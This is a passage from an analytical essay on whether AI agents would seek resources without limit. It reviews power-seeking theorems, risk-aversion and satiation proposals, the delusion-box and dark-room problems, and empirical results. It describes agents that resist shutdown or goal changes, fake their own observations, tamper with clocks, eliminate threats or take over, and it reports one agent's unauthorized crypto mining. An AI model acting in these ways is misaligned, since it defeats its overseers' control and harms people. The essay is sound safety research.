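*Prediction* takes the point about rivals much further. It argues that because an agent can never be completely certain that no other superintelligence exists, it should keep increasing its intelligence until a further increase would lower its chance of success, which could take billions of years. But uncertainty alone doesn't justify unlimited preparation. If our trader thinks there is only a 1% chance that it has a rival, and that the rival would own 1,000 units, it should buy about 2,200 units at a dollar each and then stop, even though it hasn't ruled the rival out. To justify a computer the size of a planet, the stake has to be enormous compared with what the agent gives up to build it, as it might be for an agent that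 wants to fill the universe with something and gives up nothing by expanding.

The two traders would win just as often if they agreed to buy a single unit each, and each would save nearly 250,000 dollars. *Prediction* overlooks this saving when it claims that an AI would gain nothing by leaving computation to a rival, on the grounds that there is no skill it couldn't acquire for itself. But each trader would be tempted to break the agreement. Bostrom suggests that agents able to change their own goals could make keeping their word a final goal and let others verify it. If they could do so reliably, the race might end in an agreement.

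Fighting over resources also has downsides. Shulman (2010) argues in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that an AI's motive for conflict depends on how much it expects to gain from fighting compared with cooperating. An AI that could plausibly but not confidently defeat humanity is less likely to win, and therefore also has less reason to try. Bostrom adds that nobody yet fully understands the strategic considerations. An agent might even suspect that it lives in a simulation run by another superintelligence, and act on its guesses about the simulation's purpose.

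### Short horizons and limited goals

Grace notes that an agent won't necessarily want to control everything if its goals are easily satisfied or concern only the near future. A person who cares most about winning a timed game of chess shouldn't spend the game raising money for better training. Similarly, a forecaster that cares only about this August's harvest has no use for a data centre that will open in three years, though the data centre may be worth building if the forecaster also cares about every later harvest.

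A reader of *Prediction* raised temporal discounting as an objection to the planet-sized computer. The author replied that the universe is so much larger than the Earth that even an agent with a high discount rate would delay its final goal for a while to obtain more resources. An agent that discounts at a rate $r$ should wait up to $(\ln F)/r$ for a reward $F$ times as large. The Sun's output is about 2.2 billion times the share that reaches the Earth. For a reward that much larger, an agent that discounts at 1% a year would wait up to about 2,150 years, and one that discounts at 10% would wait up to about 215. An agent that halves the value of the future every day would wait only a month, which is probably too short to build anything in space.

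Designing an agent with a very short horizon is harder than it sounds. In the talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon compares such an agent to a drug addict who never thinks beyond the next dose. If its designers measure time with a clock, it might tamper with the clock. If they use a more robust definition of time, it might try to invent a time machine.

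Salamon also considers an agent that wants copies of some genome, up to $n$ of them. If $n$ is small, a trillionth of the universe is enough, and the agent prefers having that for certain to a 10% chance of having everything. If $n$ is the number that would fill the universe, the agent values the whole universe a trillion times as much as a trillionth of it, so it takes the gamble.

Suppose $n$ is far larger than the universe could hold, and the agent gives a probability of $10^{-20}$ to unknown physics that would let it make $10^{200}$ copies. That possibility outweighs everything it could do with ordinary matter, so it devotes its resources to physics experiments. A second galaxy might not double its chance of a discovery, so its returns to ordinary resources may diminish even though its goal is practically unlimited. Salamon concludes that the drive for resources is general but may be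 weaker than it first appears. This argument depends on weighting enormous rewards by their probabilities even when those probabilities are tiny, which is controversial. An agent with diminishing returns might also still want all the matter it could reach.

### Proposals to make AI systems want less

Several recent proposals would build limits of this kind into AI systems. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, start from an AI that has developed goals its makers didn't intend and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If each extra unit of resources is worth as much to it as the last, nobody can pay it enough to cooperate without offering more than half the universe. They recommend training AI systems to value wealth $w$, in dollars, by a formula such as

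$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w}.$$

This utility can never exceed 1, however rich the AI becomes. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will honour an offer of $x$ dollars, and that it will get nothing if they don't. A 50% chance of owning everything has an expected utility of 0.5, so the offer is better if $0.51(1 - e^{-0.01x})$ exceeds 0.5. This requires an offer of about 394 dollars, or roughly 10 cents a day for an AI that discounts future payments at 10% a year. An AI with a coefficient of 0.000001 instead of 0.01 would need about 3.94 million dollars, which could still be a reasonable price for the work of a superintelligence.

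An AI like this would always prefer more resources to fewer, as Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge. Their proposal aims to shape that desire because training may not be able to remove it. Under their formula, the AI would refuse any bet with a 50% chance of losing more than about 69 dollars, however large the prize, but would always accept a certain profit of one dollar, even if it already had a billion. It would therefore stop expanding if expansion meant a dangerous conflict, and continue if expansion was safe and profitable. For the same reason, the proposal can't restrain an AI that is almost certain a rebellion would succeed. Thornley and MacAskill mainly want to make deals with weaker AIs before AIs become that confident, for example by paying them to reveal their true goals.

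A reader of the newsletter of Forethought, the research organization that published the proposal, suggested that diminishing marginal utility would also stop AI systems from using up the world's resources to make sure they had finished a task. Diminishing marginal utility would help only if checking reduced the agent's utility. The agent with 32 paperclips already gains nothing from a thirty-third, but it still checks.

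Today's models are only slightly averse to risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much of a gamble's average payout a model would give up to get a guaranteed amount instead. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5% at the lowest stakes and about 15% for gambles worth 10 million dollars on average. For GPT 5.6 Sol, the figure rose from zero to about 8% over the same range. An AI that followed Thornley and MacAskill's first formula would be much more averse to risk, accepting about 69 guaranteed dollars instead of a 50% chance of any enormous sum.

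Training can make a model more risk-averse. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, 2026) wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse agent and trained four open models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, to behave as though they had been given the description every time. They then tested the models on choices presented in different ways, such as a gamble hidden inside a larger task. On these tests the best versions of the two Qwen models chose the risk-averse option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46 to 57% for models trained on worked examples. For the two Gemma models, training on worked examples did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down good bets in every test of whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. All four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards.

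None of these tests offered a model a real chance to seize power, and nobody could safely run one that did. Thornley and MacAskill report that in earlier experiments, models generalized substantially but imperfectly from small sums to astronomical ones. That is encouraging, but a model's answers about an imaginary fortune are only weak evidence that it would turn down a real one.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes giving AI systems whatever they want that takes few resources to provide, as long as they aren't caught undermining human control. An AI that wants a high score, for instance, could receive one at the end of each task. An AI that already has what it wants should be less likely to undermine human control, just as people are less likely to steal if they aren't hungry. The proposal runs into a problem when an AI also has desires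 that can't be satisfied. If 90% of its unintended motivation is a desire for high scores and 10% is a desire for power, satisfying the first leaves the desire for power as the main unintended influence on its behavior. Finding out what a model wants is also difficult. When the author tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model mostly denied having preferences, though in one of two attempts it reluctantly chose a donation to charity.

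Even if such methods worked, developers might not use them. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) points out that if a company built an AI that escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. The next AI could keep acquiring resources even though the first had stopped.

### Enough for the agent and too much for people

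An agent might want a finite quantity of resources, and stop for good once it had them, but that quantity can be enormous by human standards. The Earth receives about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's light, so an agent that wanted one billionth of the Sun's output would want more than twice as much sunlight as reaches our planet. Salamon's modest agent, content with a trillionth of the universe, might need roughly a whole galaxy.

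Yudkowsky argues that having far more resources elsewhere wouldn't give a superintelligence a reason to leave the Earth alone. He compares some people's hope that it would to expecting Bernard Arnault, who then had 170 billion dollars, to give a stranger 77 dollars, about the same fraction of his wealth as the Earth's share of the Sun's light. The comparison works for an agent that still wants more, since the Earth's sunlight would add a little to its total. But an agent that needs only half of the Sun's output could leave the Earth its light and lose nothing, so the comparison doesn't apply to it.

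Such an agent could still cause a disaster before it reaches its limit. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that it would start on Earth, where the nearest metal, energy and factories are. The easiest way to acquire a few solar systems' worth of resources might begin with stripping this planet, even if the agent could acquire just as much without doing so. It might also regard people as a threat, particularly if they could build a second superintelligence with goals of its own.

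Sparing people would take very little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive uses about 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing their food takes many times more, but still a tiny share of what the Sun produces. An agent that cared even slightly about people could easily leave them enough, but a limit on how much an agent wants does not make it care about them.

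## What formal models of resource seeking prove

Bostrom's case for continued acquisition is informal and rests on examples such as the self-copying probe and the 32 paperclips. Other researchers have built mathematical models of agents that can acquire resources, and proved what such agents would do under stated assumptions. In the two best-known models, the agent already knows the probability of each result of each action and finds the best plan without effort, so it could not benefit from better predictions. The theorems therefore concern what an agent would still do to get resources for acting once its predictive returns have fallen to zero.

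### Taking resources from a region the agent does not care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the universe as a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent acts in each region, using the resources it has sent there. An action can use up resources or produce new ones, which the agent can then use anywhere. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total score.

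Suppose people live in a region whose state makes no difference to the agent's total. The agent could cover the region with solar panels, which take energy to build but later return more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan like this a "cheap lunch" if it always returns the resources the agent put in and at some point yields extra.

The first theorem covers an agent whose best plan leaves it enough spare resources to start a "cheap lunch" in a region it doesn't care about. At least one of its best plans then takes resources from that region. A plan that leaves the region alone may be equally good, so the theorem doesn't prove that the agent will take the resources.

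The other two theorems do require it. Let $u$ be the best score the agent can get elsewhere without the region's resources, and $U$ the score it can get elsewhere with them. Let $\Delta$ be the most that the state of the region itself can matter to the agent, which is zero if the agent is indifferent to it. Every best plan takes resources from the region if

$$U > u + \Delta.$$

If extra resources no longer help, $U$ equals $u$ and the condition fails. The model then doesn't determine whether an indifferent agent strips the region or leaves it alone. If the agent scores the untouched region even slightly higher than a stripped one, it will leave the region alone.

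Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it but yields a unit of energy. It can use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1, and it wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose a region it doesn't care about contains 100 bits. If the other regions contain at least 100 zeros, the agent burns all 100 bits or all but one. But if they contain one 0 and the rest are 1s, it burns one bit, turns the 0 into a 1, and has no use for the other 99.

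The paper argues that the real world is closer to the first case. Each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the average square metre holds about 100 million joules of chemical energy in plants and other living matter. The argument is persuasive if an agent has a large unfinished project, but the theorems don't prove that an agent has one.

The model also treats computation crudely, because the agent finds its best plan without effort and so never needs a computer to think with. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest representing computing resources by letting the agent act more often once it has them, for example every turn instead of every hundredth. Computation then lets the agent act faster, so the model can't be used to work out how much of it an agent would want for prediction. They suspect that agents that must work out their plans might have further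 reasons to want computing power, but leave such agents to later research.

### Keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues asked what most goals have in common. Their model in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) is a Markov decision process, which has states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. The agent multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, and tries to maximize the total.

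They measure the power of a state by how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E\big[V^*(s) - R(s)\big].$$

$V^*(s)$ is the highest total reward the agent can get from state $s$ onwards. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the current state, because the agent receives it whatever it does next. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

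In a simple version of the model, the agent can shut down forever, or stay on and then settle permanently in state A or state B. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to these three states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so staying on is better in the other four. If the agent could stay on and settle in any of 99 states instead of two, shutdown would be best in 1% of the assignments.

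Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their result applies when one action leads to a larger set of possible futures than another, the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one, and the agent has no other way to reach either set. Then, among the reward functions produced by taking any one and shuffling which state gets which reward, at least as many favour the first action as favour the second. This result doesn't depend on the agent wanting more computation. A forecaster with all the machines it needs still has more futures open to it when it is on than when it is off.

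Power in this sense has steeply diminishing returns. If rewards are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent that can settle in any of $n$ states has a power of

$$\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

A second state adds 1/6, a tenth adds 1/110, and a hundredth adds about 1/10,000. An agent that knows its own rewards cares only about the states it likes best, but the average shows that an agent with a typical goal gains less from each new option than from the one before.

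A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the theorems beyond perfect planners to a wide range of decision procedures that someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting. These include any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the outcomes.

### Why a larger set of options may add nothing

Shutting down and staying on lead to different outcomes, so an agent usually has a reason to prefer one. Acquiring resources often gives an agent new options while keeping all its old ones. Suppose an agent's present machines let it bring about outcome A or B, and another data centre would also let it bring about C. Suppose too that it values the three outcomes at 3, 2 and 1, in some order.

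| Value of A, B, C | Best result without the data centre | Best result with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Having more options guarantees only that the agent is no worse off with the data centre, because it can ignore C. The agent does better only in the last two rows, where C is its favourite. In the other four rows, it can already get its favourite without the data centre, so it is indifferent to having it.

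Now suppose the data centre has a drawback that lowers its value to the agent by 0.1. The agent still acquires it in the last two rows but refuses it in the other four, whereas without the drawback no ordering gave the agent a reason to refuse.

As with the 32 paperclips, the drawback has to affect something the agent still values.

Designers can also deliberately add a drawback to acquiring resources. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) tested a method that lowers an agent's reward when its actions change how well it could achieve a range of other goals. An agent penalised this way would have a reason to refuse a data centre it gained nothing from, because the data centre would improve its ability to achieve other goals. The method made agents more cautious in small grid worlds and in larger simulations, though Turner doesn't claim that it reliably prevents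 them from seeking power.

### What follows if we know nothing about an agent's desires

In the table, the agent cares only about which outcome it gets, not how it gets there. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that a real agent might care about both. An agent that loves calculating the digits of pi may not want to take time off to gather resources, even if it would end up with more digits. Gallow therefore assigns an independent random score to every complete course of events, including the agent's own actions. In a single choice between two actions, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one, so if the choice is whether to buy a data centre, we should expect it to buy one half the time.

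One of the three biases Gallow finds is toward actions that leave less to chance. It appears when the agent has three or more actions to choose from and the scores it gives to outcomes are drawn at random from a bell curve. The expected utility of an uncertain action averages several scores, so it tends to be middling. With four equally likely results, its spread is half that of an action with only one possible result. An action needs an unusually high score to beat several others, and one with a single possible result is more likely to have it. Gallow suspects that an agent leaves more to chance when it improves its own mind, because it can't know in advance what it would choose afterwards. If so, this bias counts against acquiring computation in order to think better.

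The agent is also biased towards keeping its desires. Suppose it can choose between two prizes if it keeps its desires, but would certainly take the first prize if it changed them. There are three possible results, and only one involves changing its desires. By symmetry, each result is the best a third of the time, so the agent keeps its desires two times out of three.

The last bias is towards actions that allow more choices later. If an agent is offered a different prize on each of five days and may take only one, it takes the first only if it prefers that prize to the other four, which happens 20% of the time. This bias can also lead an agent to take risks. An agent is more likely to play Russian roulette than to stay safe if staying safe ends the game and surviving gives it the same choice again.

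Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. The bias towards keeping options open favours acquiring a data centre only if doing so leads to further choices, and otherwise the odds of acquiring it are even. Gallow also questions the claim that a superintelligence could acquire resources at little cost. A cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling it low assumes something about the agent's desires. This is a fair but limited reply to Bostrom's argument from nearly effortless expansion, because engineering determines how much energy a probe needs, even if only the agent's goals determine how much it minds using that energy.

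Under most recognizable goals, similar results get similar scores. A forecaster that wants accuracy gives nearly the same score to every course of events with the same forecast, whether or not it bought a data centre. Gallow's model excludes almost all such goals because it assigns scores independently. It is therefore better evidence about an agent whose goals are completely unknown than about one whose designers trained it to do a job.

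### When more power helps with any goal

Tarsney also draws an agent's goals at random, but the agent cares only about final outcomes. Its position is the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. In the table above, for instance, an agent that tosses a coin when it is indifferent acquires the data centre two times out of three.

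An agent with almost any goals strictly prefers a new position that extends its old set of lotteries in every direction, meaning that whatever the agent could do before, it can now shift a little more probability from any outcome to any other. It will also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computation can increase power in this way, though that takes quite a bit of idealization. The result can't apply to an agent that could already make some outcome certain, because no resource can raise a probability above 100%.

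The same framework applies to information. An agent never shrinks its set of lotteries by gathering evidence or by thinking harder about evidence it already has, as Good's theorem would suggest. Once further thinking would no longer change what the agent does, the set stays the same size and the agent is indifferent to thinking further.

Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition, and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney replies that the results also show when an agent would take risks for power, and explain why survival and information are useful for so many goals. This answers the objection, but Tarsney concedes that in real choices, one position rarely has everything another has and more. An agent usually gains some options by giving up others.

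Sometimes there may be no general answer about which of two positions gives an agent more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the first position, where it is sure to avoid the disaster, because in the second it would avoid it only 11 times in 12. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%. An agent that is nearly satisfied may therefore care more about ruling out bad outcomes than about making a particular outcome more likely, and more computation could give it the wrong kind of power.

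Tarsney thinks the results predict the most about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Trying to gain such power would help an agent achieve most goals, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt had serious drawbacks. The results predict much less in a world of many competing agents.

### From theorems to catastrophe

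The most detailed criticism of the theorems is that they don't support the conclusion people draw from them. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) grants that an agent with no concern for humanity would treat us badly. But people worry about a much wider range of agents, including those that care about us to some degree. For those agents, the outcome in the model of regions depends entirely on how much weight they give the human region. Designers would presumably set that weight high, and the agent would then move resources into the region instead of out of it.

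In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, where the universe is made of bits, an agent that cares about a region still changes it. The agent turns bits into 1s or burns them until at most a single 0 is left. If the inhabitants preferred some other pattern, the agent's concern would not help them. A high weight on the region therefore protects its inhabitants from an agent that wants their resources, but not from one that is wrong about what is good for them.

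The gap is wider for Turner and colleagues, because their theorems are about keeping options open. As Thorstad points out, they only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad also objects to the theorem's counting of options. His example replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If the outside world has 4 states where the agent could settle and Dreamland has 96, the agent's favourite state is in Dreamland in 96% of the possible preference rankings. The reasoning used to predict resistance to shutdown then implies that most agents will enter Dreamland. A defender could reply that the agent would see all the Dreamland states as much the same. That seems right, but then the number of states is little evidence of what agents want,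 including whether they would avoid shutdown.

The remaining dispute is about where an agent's goals come from. Most ways of reassigning rewards among outcomes would make an agent that prefers shutdown avoid it, but agents act on the rewards they have. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two acts would make him a robber, and he could swap in many more crimes than kindnesses, but this doesn't make it likely that he could have turned out that way.

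Turner argues that useful training methods can often produce many different goals, and that the share of settings leading to power-seeking rises with the power at stake. Turner also distinguishes knowledge from motivation, since an intelligent system may know exactly what its designers wanted and still pursue something else. Both points are reasonable, and the second is a reason not to expect understanding alone to make an AI safe. But a method that can produce many goals need not produce them at random, since designers choose the data and test the results. How often and how badly training goes wrong is an empirical question that none of the theorems covers.

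### An agent that has to pay for power

In the models so far, nothing makes power harder to get as the agent gains more of it. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, adds a rising price. The model ranks people by strength from 0 to 1, and any agent can take everything from those weaker than itself. To reach strength $y$, an AI system uses up $c(y)$ of its resources, and each further step takes at least as much as the last. If a person of strength $s$ owns $f(s)$, the AI chooses $y$ to maximize what it has left:

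$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds - c(y).$$

Suppose everyone owns the same amount, for a total of 1, and the AI needs strength $ky^2$ to take the property of the weakest fraction $y$ of humanity. It keeps going until the next person's property is worth no more than the extra strength needed to take it, which happens at $y = 1/(2k)$. With $k = 1$, it takes from the weaker half of humanity and stops. With $k = 0.4$, the extra strength needed is always less than the property is worth, so it takes everything. Gans's proposition gives conditions for this second result, the "paperclip apocalypse". The AI may therefore take everything even when each person is harder to take from than the last, because the difficulty may not rise fast enough to stop it.

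Suppose instead that the AI has no use for more than 0.3 of the total. With $k = 0.4$, it can get that much by overpowering the weakest 35% of people. Overpowering the rest would neither help nor harm it, because the extra strength would use up only surplus resources. Gans also notes that usefulness depends on technology. A paperclip factory can use only certain metals, so most resources are worthless to it until it learns to make clips from something else. An agent that seems to have enough resources may therefore start acquiring more after it discovers a new use for them.

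Gans argues for self-restraint on different grounds, assuming that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power requires one that specializes in power. That helper would become stronger than the AI that switched it on and take that AI's resources. An AI built to make paperclips would foresee this and never switch the helper on, for the same reason that people should hesitate to switch on the paperclip AI. It could safely use a research helper that doesn't accumulate power. Because it couldn't take resources by force, it would have to trade for them.

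This restraint limits the ways an agent acquires resources but not the amount. A paperclip maker could still buy data centres for as long as they were worth the price. Gans acknowledges that the argument fails if an AI can improve itself directly while keeping its goals. The argument also assumes that every helper has a conflicting goal. That looks doubtful because current language models can run many copies of themselves on parts of a task, although the copies can still behave in ways the original didn't intend.

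### What AI agents have done so far

There is less evidence about real systems than there is theory. In *SysAdmin* (2026), Propensity Labs had leading language models run a realistic but isolated computer system and looked for five kinds of power-seeking, one of which was acquiring more resources than the task required. After correcting for errors in the automated grading, it estimated rates between zero and about 5%, depending on the model. The test detected power-seeking every time the researchers explicitly told models to seek power, so the low rates probably aren't due to an insensitive test. The rates combine all five behaviours, so the rate for acquiring resources alone could be lower. Models exploited loopholes in their instructions or resisted changes to their goals more often than they acquired extra resources. Their resistance to goal changes fits Gallow's analysis, which supports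 goal preservation but not resource acquisition.

*Let It Flow* (2025) is the technical report on ROME, an agent developed by researchers affiliated with Alibaba. It describes a training system in which agents practise tasks in isolated environments and learn from rewards. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), the report also documents unauthorized cryptocurrency mining during ROME's training. Mining uses computation to earn money and doesn't improve any forecast, so the incident is not a case of an agent seeking better predictions.

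Neither case tests the argument for stopping. To test it, researchers could give an agent a forecasting task, let it request more computation, and vary how much the extra computation improves its forecasts. If the agent kept making requests after more computation no longer improved its forecasts, they could add a small penalty for each request and see whether it stopped.

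## Doing nothing after acquisition stops

Suppose a penalty on requests works, and the wheat forecaster stops asking for computation. If it then goes idle, it might have finished its job, or it might have made its observations so easy to predict that nothing is left to work out. It might be saving its resources for a time when they will achieve more, or its designers might have made it lazy. These four agents could look the same from outside for a while, but they would react differently to someone who came to switch them off.

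### A finished job

The sea squirt, which digests part of its brain once it has settled on a rock, does more than stop acquiring computation. It gets rid of some that it already has. An intelligent agent might do the same, as Bostrom notes, if it can rely on expert advice instead of its own knowledge. It might even delete part of its final goal, if storing that part takes more resources than the small chance of ever applying it is worth. (Bostrom jokes that academics sometimes see something similar in colleagues who get tenure.)

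Suppose the forecaster wants only to deliver an accurate forecast this August, and each unit of energy it uses slightly lowers its score. By September, nothing it does can affect the forecast. Any further action would only lower its score, so it does nothing, and if staying on uses power, it switches itself off. It would also let a technician switch it off, because resisting would use energy and gain it nothing.

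Few jobs leave an agent with nothing more to do. If the forecaster wants the ministry's archive to contain an accurate forecast, it has a reason to make backups and keep watch, because somebody could alter the archive next year. This reason lasts until further precautions would use more resources than they are worth, as with the 32 paperclips. Such an agent may be idle most of the time, but it would have a reason to resist a technician who wanted to delete the files.

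### The dark room

A *prediction-seeking agent*, whose final goal is to predict its own observations correctly, doesn't need to finish anything and can choose observations that are easy to predict. A forecaster of this kind might point its cameras at a wall instead of the fields.

Neuroscientists and philosophers have long argued about a similar case. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, brains work to minimize surprise. Critics asked why animals don't then find a dark, unchanging room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this puzzle through a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

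The usual reply is that surprise depends on what an agent expects. If an agent's model $m$ gives an observation $o$ the probability $p(o\mid m)$, its surprise at seeing $o$ is

$$-\ln p(o\mid m).$$

Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1% and divides the other 99% equally among 50 sights in a sunny meadow. Every observation in a dark room is the same, but each has a surprise of 4.6, compared with only 3.9 for each sight in the meadow, where the animal never knows which sight comes next. By this measure, the meadow is the better place to stay. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains that most agents would find it very surprising to be shut in a dark room because evolution and learning give them such expectations.

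The reply works only if the animal doesn't revise its model. If a week in the dark taught it to expect darkness, the room would stop being surprising. So some expectations have to persist despite the evidence, and an expectation like that, which the agent acts to fulfil, is hard to tell apart from a goal. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes explicit that what counts as the minimum depends on whether the model includes preferences. A bat might be content in a dark room that a person would leave.

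The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith concludes that there must be more to perception and action than reducing surprise. A review titled *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* replies that this misunderstands the theory, since what surprises an agent differs between species and individuals. But if the theory's defenders can attribute to an animal whatever expectations fit its behavior, it is unclear what the theory rules out. *The Problems with Prediction* lists this among several worries behind the dark-room problem. Others are whether the theory can explain exploration and whether it can predict where an animal will go if not to the dark room.

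The reply offers little reassurance about a prediction-seeking machine, because nobody has given the forecaster an aversion to blank walls like the aversion to thirst that animals evolved. Its designers could build in a fixed expectation that it will be looking at wheat, but that would give it a second goal besides prediction.

### The delusion box

In Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), the agent can choose what it observes without having to find a dark room. Everything it observes passes through a "delusion box", which at first changes nothing but which the agent can reprogram at any step. Ring and Orseau consider four idealized agents with unlimited computing power, so none of them needs more.

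A reinforcement-learning agent wants as much reward as possible, and its reward, a number between 0 and 1, arrives as part of what it observes. It can set the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to there being a box at all, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, because even without a box the agent can't get more than 1. It will therefore use the box once

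$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r},$$

if not before. An agent that earns 0.5 honestly will do so by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. One that earns 0.9 has less to gain, and may hold out until it is 91% sure.

A goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the score. Suppose it could use the box to fake the right observations in three steps but would need ten to reach the goal in reality. Faking is worth at least $P \times 2^{-3}$ and reaching the goal is worth $2^{-10}$, so the agent uses the box if $P$ is above $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8%.

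The prediction-seeking agent scores a point for each observation it predicts correctly. While it learns how its world works, it makes roughly $-\log_2 \rho$ mistakes, where $\rho$ is the probability it initially gave that world. If that probability was $2^{-1000}$, it makes about a thousand mistakes. But it makes far fewer if it learns only that its world contains a delusion box. It can then use the box to replace its observations with an endless sequence of zeros and predict every one correctly.

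Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which wants to reduce its uncertainty about how the world works, has no lasting use for the box, because a row of zeros it wrote itself can't rule out any hypothesis about the world outside it.

An agent that has blocked out the world may still act on it. Ring and Orseau next suppose that something outside the agent can overwrite its program. A reinforcement learner that always sees a reward of 1 can lose that reward only if its program changes, so under some simplifying conditions it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It can still see threats, because the box needs to alter only the reward and can leave the agent's other observations unchanged. The goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box, and Ring and Orseau suggest that it could protect itself by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

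The prediction-seeking agent is in a worse position because it has to look at the world to live longer, and it will then get some predictions wrong. It can avoid mistakes only by replacing everything it sees with its own predictions, which leaves it unable to see the world. Ring and Orseau think it may find the box appealing anyway. These conclusions rest more on informal arguments than on proofs, but the reasoning is simple and doesn't seem to depend much on the details.

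As a remedy, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* favours defining what an agent wants in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations. The forecaster would then care about the harvest it believes farmers brought in, and it would know that zeros on a screen don't change how much wheat is in the barn. This requires an accurate model, but an agent without one has more basic problems, since it might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer. The remedy removes the reason to fake observations, but a forecaster that wants only accuracy could still make the real harvest easy to predict by burning the fields and forecasting zero.

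### Waiting for a colder universe

An agent might also idle because its resources will achieve more later. Effective computation gets cheaper every year, so a forecaster that won't need an answer until next summer has good reason to put off buying chips. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) applies the same idea to the future of the universe. It suggests that we see no aliens because advanced civilizations are aestivating, or lying dormant until the universe cools.

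The physics starts with Landauer's limit. A computer that irreversibly erases one bit of information must give off at least

$$E = kT\ln 2$$

of energy as heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, about $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin, and $T$ is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. In principle, a computer can avoid most erasures by working reversibly, so that it could retrace every step. But it will still make errors, and correcting them means erasing bits.

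The coldest convenient place to put the heat is the background radiation that fills space, now at about 2.7 kelvin. At that temperature, a joule can power at most $4 \times 10^{22}$ erasures. As the universe expands, the radiation cools, until in about 1.4 trillion years it levels off near $2.7 \times 10^{-30}$ kelvin. A joule could then power about $10^{30}$ times as many erasures. Converting the Earth's mass into energy at that point would power more computation than converting the whole observable universe would today.

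Sandberg and colleagues expect the practical gain from waiting to be smaller, though still astronomical. Computers run warmer than their surroundings, and below about $10^{-8}$ kelvin quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors. The universe will get that cold in about 270 billion years, which might be a sensible time to wake up. Its temperature will eventually level off. If it kept cooling at the same rate forever, waiting a little longer would always be better, and the agent would never compute anything.

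Only an extremely patient agent would wait this long. The number of erasures a joule can power grows by several billionths of one per cent a year, so an agent that discounts the future any faster should start computing now. Sandberg and colleagues answer that a civilization able to pause its own minds might count only the time it experiences, in which case the wait would seem instantaneous. But it could still lose its resources while paused, and a one-in-a-billion chance of that each year would mean an expected loss more than ten times the yearly gain from cooling.

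Under the hypothesis, the civilization also acquires a great deal before it idles. It spreads out to secure its raw materials, then has to keep control of them while it sleeps. An agent with modest goals could stay at home and live off one planet, but Sandberg and colleagues consider that risky, because a more expansive neighbour might turn up.

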